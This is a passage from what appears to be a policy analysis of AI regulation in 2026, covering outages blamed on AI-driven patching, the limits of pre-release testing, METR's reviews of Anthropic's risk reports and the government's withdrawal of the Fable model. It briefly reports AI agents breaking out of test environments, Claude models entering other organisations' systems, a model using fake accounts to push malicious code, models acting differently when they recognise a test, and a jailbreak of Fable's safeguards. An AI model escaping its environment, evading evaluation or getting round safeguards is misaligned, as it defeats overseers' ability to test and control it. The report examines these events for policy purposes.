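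ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the FAA outage happened when workers were replacing copper wire with fiber-optic cable at a site in Arkansas, and the new connection flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. The FAA stopped installing new routers. On December 1 its head told Congress that the trouble came from a new router on a flawed fiber-optic line, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). The FAA had introduced an AI tool for air traffic days before the outage, but none of these explanations involves it.

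### JPMorgan Chase, other banks and the NSA

JPMorgan customers faced transaction delays on Monday, November 16. *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026) reports that the bank blamed a software bug affecting its internal hardware and expected to fix the problem by the end of the day. Some customers saw a message that services weren't available, but the bank said they could still access their accounts and money.

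It is less clear how many other banks had failures of their own. Bussewitz and Sweet write that users also reported problems with Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and the payment service Zelle. But Zelle's operator said its network was fully operational, and Veiga reports that services at Bank of America, Citigroup and other banks were working, apart from slow transactions with JPMorgan. A customer whose transfer to a JPMorgan account is stuck can't tell which bank is at fault and may blame the wrong one.

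Two days later, Forlini (2026) nevertheless wrote in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America and Wells Fargo had also had outages that week. Neither bank appears to have published how long its outage lasted or how many customers it affected.

The NSA reported "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" on November 17 and said its most important capabilities remained fully operational. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) cites a defense official who identified the affected system as NSANet, which employees use for classified information. News outlets disagreed about whether the network was down or working intermittently. According to EconoTimes' *NSA Reports Internal Systems Degraded During Scheduled Maintenance* (2026), the agency did not say when it had fully restored service. On the same day,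 Apple blamed an internal update for outages of its services, including the App Store.

### The explanation given to Congress

Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress a fuller explanation. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the Sun's report. According to this explanation, banks and agencies had used AI models to look for flaws in their own systems and found a great many. Because attackers have similar tools, staff hurried to install patches for the flaws before anyone could exploit them, and the patches temporarily overwhelmed the systems. A congressional official said organizations were installing more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

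The work of fixing software flaws had grown. Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on repairing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos.

More patches mean more failures, even if each patch is as safe as before. Suppose a patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, and the risks are independent. With 170 patches, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.999^170, or about 16 percent. With 1,400 patches, it is about 75 percent. If staff also cut tests short to save time, each patch is more likely to cause a failure.

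Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave a similar explanation in public on November 17. He said AI was finding flaws at unprecedented speed, and the pressure to fix them quickly could strain systems not built for such rapid change. He called this assessment preliminary, and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that his statement did not establish a common cause. The next day his spokesperson went further and told Fortune that botched patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages".

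On November 24, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, made the clearest public statement from a bank. Betz reports that he blamed AI-driven security patching and assured customers that their money was safe.

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, gave a vaguer explanation. He said he was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack, and that organizations were putting "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). His description fits the FAA's router at least as well as it fits a bank's patches.

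Microsoft and the FAA have explained their outages in the most detail, and neither explanation involves AI. For the banks and the NSA, the evidence is limited to brief statements and unnamed sources. In public, JPMorgan has mentioned only a bug, and the NSA only routine maintenance. Both statements could be consistent with what Congress heard, since a patch can introduce a bug and staff often install patches during maintenance. But bank executives have a reason to prefer the explanation Congress heard, because a bank looks better if it broke its systems while protecting customers than if it made a mistake. As late as November 24, Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

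Rushed patching is a plausible but unproven cause of the bank and NSA outages. The FAA outage shows how easily an organization can overwhelm an old system even when AI is not involved.

### Would approval have prevented the bank outages?

If the explanation given to Congress is correct, advocates of pre-deployment approval can argue that the arrival of a powerful model set the pace of repairs, and that the government should have been able to slow the process. But Anthropic had already held Mythos back from general release while JPMorgan and other selected companies used it to find flaws. An agency that approved this arrangement would have changed nothing, and one that barred even those companies from using the model would have spared the banks the rush only by leaving them unaware of the flaws.

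An agency could have helped more by controlling how quickly companies learned of the flaws. It could have approved Mythos on the condition that Anthropic and its partners report the most dangerous flaws first and the rest over several months. The government could also pace the reports without deciding whether a model may be released, for example through the clearinghouse for repairs that President Trump's June order created.

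Whether extra time would be enough depends on how many more flaws are found. A bank that learns of 1,400 flaws and can properly test 400 patches a month needs three and a half months to catch up. If it learns of another 1,400 every month, it falls behind by 1,000 a month, and no delay is long enough. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he hopes the number will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. By mid-November Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, according to the security firm Qualys, so there was little sign of a fall yet.

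Opponents of approval can reply that no model malfunctioned, which is true as far as anyone has reported. The flaws were in the banks' software before AI found them. Opponents can also say that holding models back would have left the flaws open, but how much that matters depends on whether attackers would have found them. According to a count by the security firm VulnCheck, cited by Reuters, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4 percent. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 19 of 1,400 flaws. A bank that knew which 19 could patch those immediately and the rest later, but in practice it has to guess. Once a flaw is public, attackers can try to use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

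Supporters of point-of-use regulation can argue that the missing safeguard was proper testing of each change at the bank. Several specialists describe such failures. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches". John Cosgrove, a security adviser, told Reuters that banks had focused on using AI to cut costs and had built up a "technical deficit". If he is right, supervisors could have demanded better maintenance long before Mythos existed.

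But if a supervisor required a full test of every patch, banks would leave some flaws open for longer. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. A bank could reduce the disruption by installing each patch on a few machines first and keeping a quick way to remove it. However, a trial on a few machines might not reveal a defect like Microsoft's, which appeared only under heavy load. Even the NSA, which advises other organizations on cybersecurity, apparently had the same trouble with its own patches.

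On the evidence so far, a rule about how banks install patches would have come closer to preventing these outages than a rule about releasing models. Even politicians who blamed AI proposed measures other than a release rule. Senator Mark Warner, who is due to become chairman of the intelligence committee, wants a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities (Walsh, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*). Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration to use AI for defense and to regulate autonomous agents (Cirrone, 2026, *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats*).

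### What the banks' records could show

JPMorgan presumably knows which change introduced its bug. If it was an ordinary software update, the outage had nothing to do with AI-found flaws and doesn't support requiring approval for AI models. If it was an urgent security patch, the bank should have records of who found the flaw, whether they used AI, and how long the bank had to fix it. A short deadline set by an AI developer or software supplier would strengthen the case for approval, because a government agency might have extended it. Signs that attackers were already using the flaw would weaken that case, because waiting would have been dangerous.

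The test records matter as much. If staff skipped a test that would have caught the fault, the case for stricter rules at banks is much stronger. If the patch passed every reasonable test and failed only in live use, none of the three positions would have prevented the outage, and banks would do better to practice removing faulty patches quickly.

The OCC supervises national banks, so it is in a good position to ask for these records. A source told Reuters that the OCC had contacted banks to assess the impact of the outages and had asked about their communication with customers. By early December, neither the OCC nor JPMorgan appeared to have published a technical account like Microsoft's 15-page one.

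### Why no financial crisis followed

JPMorgan's bug delayed payments but did not destroy the money. A company that receives $1 million a day late loses about $110 in interest at an annual rate of 4 percent. The delay becomes dangerous when the company needs that money to pay someone else the same day, and a longer outage puts more companies in that position. JPMorgan expected to finish its repairs within a day.

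The disruption also had a natural limit, because banks could still pay each other as long as JPMorgan wasn't involved.

Depositors also had little reason to doubt JPMorgan, the largest bank in the country. It quickly said that a bug was the cause and that customers still had access to their money, while officials repeatedly denied that there had been an attack. One wealth manager told Reuters that he didn't expect outages like these to affect consumer confidence much. That is only one person's opinion, but TSB's much longer disruption in 2018 didn't cause a run either.

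## Would tests before release catch these failures?

Testing an AI model before release would not have revealed the fault behind the November outages, because no model is known to have malfunctioned. Other failures would be easier to foresee. How much a tester could learn from the model alone depends mainly on which of the four routes the failure takes.

### What a tester can see

Hacking ability is the easiest to measure, because the model has it wherever it is deployed. A tester can build a copy of a substation's network, tell the model to open the circuit breakers, and count how often it succeeds. A single success shows that the model has the ability. The UK's AI Security Institute has built simulated networks for this kind of test, including one with an industrial control system.

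A model's failure at a task in testing proves much less than a success would. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts has a 90 percent chance of failing all ten attempts in a short test (0.99^10), but an attacker who lets it try 300 times has a 95 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). Attackers may also find better tools or instructions than the tester did.

A model that refuses harmful requests during a test may not refuse them later. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, points out that attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-source model after its release. An agency would have to judge such a model by what it can do without its safeguards, and the most capable open models might never pass.

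A tester can also find some of the mistakes a model would make in a control room. The tester could give it alarms with one measurement missing and check whether its reply requests the number or includes a made-up one. Every utility that installed the model would have the same problem, so finding it early would help them all. But the tester would not see the sensors that feed the model, the switches it may operate or the staff who check its advice. In the earlier example of a switching assistant, an engineer's review cut dangerous errors by a factor of 20, and no test of the model could show whether a utility would employ an engineer to do that review.

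To check for correlated action, a tester could give a thousand copies of a model the same bad news about a bank and count how many decide to withdraw. The risk also depends on how much money such agents control. If they all withdraw at once from the bank described earlier, which has deposits of 95 and cash of 15, it can pay them from its cash as long as they control less than 15/95, or about 16 percent, of its deposits. The same model with the same test result is therefore harmless when the agents' share is 2 percent and dangerous when it is 20 percent.

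Indirect failures depend on how institutions respond. A tester could have counted the flaws that Mythos found in a sample of banking software and warned of a backlog of repairs. But the tester could not have predicted an outage without also knowing how each bank checks its patches.

### How many clean trials are enough

The failures that matter most on a grid or a payment network are rare, and ruling out a rare failure takes a lot of testing. If a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

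To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000. By this standard, ten successes in ten runs, the best result in the grid-agent benchmarks, rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. (The 3/n shortcut is a little too pessimistic when n is that small.)

Testers could run 30,000 trials on a computer in about two days if each took ten minutes and 100 copies of the test ran side by side. But 1 in 10,000 is a lenient target. At that error rate, an assistant that makes 10,000 recommendations a year at each utility would still make about one dangerous recommendation a year at each, and a system that handles a million payments a day would get 100 wrong a day. To show that the assistant makes a dangerous recommendation less than once a century at each utility, testers would need three million trials without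 one, which would take the same 100 copies about seven months.

Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice 1 percent of the time in extreme heat and never otherwise. Testers who used only ordinary days would see no dangerous advice, however many trials they ran. During a week of extreme heat, when the grid has the least capacity to spare, the assistant would make about 190 recommendations, and about two would be dangerous.

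Trials can also be less independent than they look. If testers write 100 emergencies and vary each one 300 times, they have 30,000 trials. But if the model's answer hardly changes between variations of the same emergency, the evidence is closer to that from 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

A low failure rate also doesn't show whether failures will happen at the same time. Suppose 100 utilities run separate systems, each of which fails on one day in 10,000. The chance that they all fail on the same day is effectively zero. If they all run one model with a defect that the same event triggers everywhere, they will fail together about once in 27 years. Each utility's failure rate is the same in both cases, so tests of a single copy can't distinguish the two.

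Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute both found that the company's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree on whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. If it was awareness, more tests of the same kind would be misleading in the same way.

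### What public testers could do in 2026

The US government's small testing center, CAISI (now formally the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), evaluates the safety and capabilities of advanced models. It also has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let it test their models since 2024, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that many other leading developers joined them in 2026.

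ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April a new director left within days, and the next resigned after a few months. By early November the center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders could not judge how good its tests were. Neither CAISI nor the UK institute appears to have published a test of how well a frontier model would help run a power grid or screen payments.

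More money would help, but the testing methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology found that testers have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even hacking and weapons-related abilities. The government has classified intelligence and secure computers that no company can match, but it lacks the arrangements for using them to test models. The institute still thought a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

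Outside testers have had very limited access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. The assessment covered only the model's ability to do AI research, so it would have been of little use to a utility or a bank.

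Tests can also cause harm. AI agents have broken out of test environments, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of a different kind, in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems after a misconfiguration left the test connected to the internet.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods

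In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models to be low. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

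This doubt matters to an approving agency because a clean result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose an agency initially gives a model a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and its tests never fail a safe model. If the tests catch 90 percent of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If they catch only 20 percent, a clean result lowers it only to about 8 percent.

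Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not redact anything. The review concerns hidden goals, which are much harder to test for than hacking ability or bad demand forecasts. It is therefore a reason to distrust a general certificate of safety, but not every narrow test.

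Greater access did not remove the uncertainty. By November, METR had seen a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. A government agency could insist on seeing everything, but it would still have to interpret the same ambiguous data.

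Tests also become less informative as models improve. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress. The post also describes a gap in one of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse that went unnoticed for eleven months.

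### Regular checks inside the companies

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, thinks release is the wrong moment for the main check. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she argues that companies have very strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so any test or approval required before release could "easily turn out to be rushed". Models can also do harm before release, if someone misuses them inside the company or they leak to an adversary. She would instead assess the most capable models within each company regularly, "say, quarterly".

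Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In mid-July 2026, the company's most capable model was an unreleased one that its risk report calls Model 2.

Quarterly visits could still come too late. If examiners visit every 13 weeks and a model spends six weeks inside the company, a visit falls within those six weeks only about 46 percent of the time (6/13). Monthly visits would always fall within them but would need roughly three times as many examiners. Regulators could also require a company to notify examiners whenever a new model becomes its most capable one.

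Toh (2026) raises a similar concern in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Toh wants safeguards to address risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. LawAI, a legal research group, quotes its managing director for US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, who wants "greater visibility into internal deployments" and mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate.

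A slow approval process could increase the danger from AI used inside companies. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that delays may leave a large gap between public models and those companies use internally. Its main concern is an AI that takes over its developer's research, and it argues that blocking the public release of such a system would probably come too late. For grids, the more immediate worry is that organizations preparing their defenses would know less about the AI capabilities attackers might soon have.

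Something like Toner's proposal has already begun without a law. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team.

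Amodei compared such embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The objection about authority is fair, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Toner wants a technically capable government agency to do this work, and also wants outside audits and legal liability.

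Her checks would help most against AI-enabled attacks, since examiners could discover a new hacking ability while utilities still had time to prepare. This wouldn't require giving regulators a veto, and Toner suggests in an article on the website of Encode, an advocacy group, that bringing them in as advisers before release might be preferable. She says it would have been better for CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to have early access to Mythos and help infrastructure companies coordinate their defenses. The checks would do little about operating failures, such as errors in forecasting a utility's demand, because these can occur only after the utility installs the model.

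### How advocates of approval can reply

Few advocates claim that a single test is enough. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, by the European think tank CFG, calls testing before release necessary but not sufficient, and notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. Advocates can answer much of the criticism by proposing approval in several steps.

An agency could approve a model in stages. It might first allow ten utilities to use the model only for advice, with an engineer checking every recommendation. If each utility asked for 10,000 recommendations a year, the group would collect 30,000 trials in under four months, using real sensors and real staff. The engineers would catch most of the dangerous advice and could record it. But a trial from March to June would include no winter storm and perhaps no heat wave.

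Testers can create those conditions in a simulator. They could replay the afternoon of the 2003 blackout with different details each time and check whether the model detects that the alarms have stopped. A bank could run a model on a copy of last year's payments and compare its decisions with the fraud that was later found. Simulated markets with many agents could reveal some correlated action, which tests of a single copy would miss. But a simulator contains only what its designers included, and one of the grid benchmarks left out voltage limits. The agency would also need data from the utilities and banks, so a better simulation would be closer to a test of the installation.

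Approval could also lapse when the developer changes the model, which would prevent utilities from using a version the agency hasn't tested. However, 30,000 clean trials of the old version provide little evidence about the new one unless the tester assumes that the change did no harm. An agency would probably need a short set of tests for small changes and a full review for large ones, which would give developers a reason to describe every change as small.

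The last reply is monitoring after release, which can find problems that nobody thought to test for. In June 2026, Amazon told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that worked on Anthropic's Fable. Sources told Axios that Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. So the government can act quickly against a model that runs on its developer's computers, though in this case another company found the problem. Monitoring also misses some problems. Anthropic overlooked one incident when it first searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, and found it only in August while gathering records for METR.

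Withdrawing a model quickly would create its own danger for a grid. A control room that depended on Fable would have lost it with 90 minutes' notice, perhaps during a storm. Before an agency used such a power on a model that utilities relied on, it would have to know that their operators could manage without the model.

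## Would the approving agency be captured or politicized?

A government that can force a company to take an AI model off the market, as the US government in effect did in June 2026, can also use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. In regulatory capture, companies influence the agency to serve their own interests. In political control, elected leaders or their appointees use the agency for purposes other than safety, such as punishing a company they dislike. The two problems need different remedies, because an agency that is well protected from the president can still be too close to the industry.

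### How companies capture a regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Suppose a rule keeps out new competitors, and 100 million customers each pay an extra $2 a year because of it. If five companies split the $200 million equally, each gets $40 million. A company could spend millions a year on lobbyists to keep the rule and still profit, while a customer who spent an afternoon fighting it would lose more than $2 worth of time. The companies therefore lobby harder than the public, even though the public loses at least as much as they gain.

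Frontier AI has about five leading developers, so the industry is as concentrated as Stigler's argument requires. The developers also know more about their models than any official does. An agency that can't run its own tests has to rely on the developers' figures, and its examiners may gradually come to see problems the way the developers do.

Staff also move between regulators and the companies they regulate. A 2016 study of cancer-drug reviewers at the FDA, published in the medical journal BMJ, found that 15 of the 26 who left went on to work or consult for drug companies. That doesn't prove they had been lenient. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that the prospect of a private job generally made them tougher, apparently because aggressive work showed off their skill. Companies may also welcome strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to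 follow, as Lyons fears would happen with AI licensing.

Capture is hard to prove, because an agency that does what companies want may agree with them. David Moss and Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, set a demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture has to show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

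If companies captured an agency that approves AI models, the agency could approve a model whose developer had played down a weakness that matters in a power grid control room. It could also reject a safer model from a new company, leaving utilities and banks reliant on fewer suppliers.

### What happened at the FDA

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) attributes much of the FDA's behavior to its wish to protect its standing with doctors, scientists, patients and politicians. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, resisted repeated pressure from a manufacturer to approve the sedative thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. The case made the agency famous for caution, a reputation that later officials could lose by approving a dangerous drug.

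Concern for reputation can also speed up approval. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the diseases they treated got more news coverage and had richer patient organizations. Patients can influence an agency if they organize, even though Stigler's theory would count them among the scattered losers.

A later paper by Carpenter shows mathematically that an honest regulator could still favor established companies. One reason is that the first drug for a disease is more urgent than the fifth, and another is that the regulator has more experience with companies that apply often. So if an AI agency approved OpenAI's tenth model faster than a start-up's first, that wouldn't prove the agency had been captured.

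The FDA has sometimes been too close to companies it regulates. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, although ten of its eleven outside advisers had judged the evidence insufficient and the other was uncertain. Congressional investigators later called the process "rife with irregularities", including undocumented contacts between the agency and Biogen. But patient groups had also pressed for approval.

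Politicians have also overruled the FDA. In 2011 the agency's scientists and commissioner wanted to let people of all ages buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the agency to refuse. A federal judge ruled in 2013 that her decision was "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". The manufacturer had wanted the approval, so capture can't explain the refusal.

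Concern for its reputation would probably make an AI agency most careful about failures that the public could trace to it. If criminals used an approved model to attack a bank, the agency would face hearings within days. But if an approved model overestimated how much power a line could carry, and the line later failed in a storm, investigators might never discover the model's part in it. The agency would have less reason to look for that kind of mistake because it would be less likely to be blamed.

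### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when the software misfired in a simulator, a delay the company considered catastrophic. Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of the result, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents in these positions said they had felt undue pressure.

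Part of this was deception rather than capture. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. But the committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts on other safety questions. Much as Stigler described, aircraft manufacturers had also lobbied for expanded delegation, and they got it in a law the president signed 24 days before the first crash.

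*Certified Safe*, the detailed proposal based on FAA certification, would also have the developer run the tests. It adds protections, such as repeating a secret sample of the tests, but the sample is useful only if the agency's staff can choose it well. CAISI, the government's small AI testing center, would face companies with far more specialists than it has.

### Capture in AI policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on how companies influence AI rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials toward some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. They worried mostly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasized some goals. The interviews don't measure how often capture happens.

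Agenda-setting matters for grids and banks. Frontier developers talk mostly about hacking, weapons and loss of control, and the laws described earlier focus on the same dangers. Companies may have steered officials away from bad load forecasts and frozen bank accounts, but officials could also have decided themselves that other regulators should handle those problems.

Regulating utilities instead of AI models wouldn't avoid capture. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose alarms failed before the 2003 blackout, admitted in 2021 that it had paid $4.3 million to a man about to become the state's chief utility regulator, in return for his help. He denied wrongdoing and died before trial. But his authority covered only Ohio, while a captured national agency could approve the same defective model for every utility in the country.

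### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable

The events of 2026 test both fears for AI itself. President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security in May but called it off because he worried it would weaken American companies' lead over China, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. He signed a milder version on June 2.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can volunteer such a model for government review for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", not before public release, as most news reports say. If those partners then get a head start of their own, the public waits longer. The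 order rules out mandatory licensing. It gave officials 60 days to work out the review procedure, so they had not yet agreed on one when the first dispute began ten days later.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. It also released Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to selected partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its deployment. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report that officials had raised no objection to the planned release.

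Three days later the government changed its position. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

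The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter relied on a power in a 2018 law on emerging technologies, and that one expert said the department had never used that power before. Export lawyers questioned whether it applied, because customers use these models remotely and the rules don't control remote access.

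### What the two sides said

Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Officials also complained about Anthropic's response, and one told Fox Business that the company hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

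Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a weakness like that would stop nearly all new releases. The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

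Anthropic then tested the claim on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

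But Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. That would be much more serious than what Anthropic described. The government doesn't appear to have published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right, though Anthropic's is more detailed.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had also had no interagency review and that none was required. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the part of the department that includes CAISI did such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they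 were extremely strong.

### GPT-5.6 and the return of Anthropic's models

OpenAI was next, in what Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first case of the US government asking an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Two White House offices made the request because, according to a source, GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, also spoke with Altman.

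On June 26 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, all approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including the people who defend computer networks, and should not become the long-term default. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the strongest version, had found flaws in two web browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack.

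The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including cybersecurity teams and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick praised "significant progress" and said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. For a few days, Mythos was available while Fable, the safer model, wasn't. This makes some sense because officials knew who would be using Mythos, while anyone could have used Fable.

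Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business. Fable returned worldwide the next day with a filter that, by Anthropic's measurements, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The government continued to control who could use GPT-5.6 into July. On July 7, after more testing by CAISI, a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official rejected the term, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." That was formally correct, but about a week later Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they didn't follow the voluntary route. A developer that had seen Anthropic lose two products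 could reasonably treat the next request as an order.

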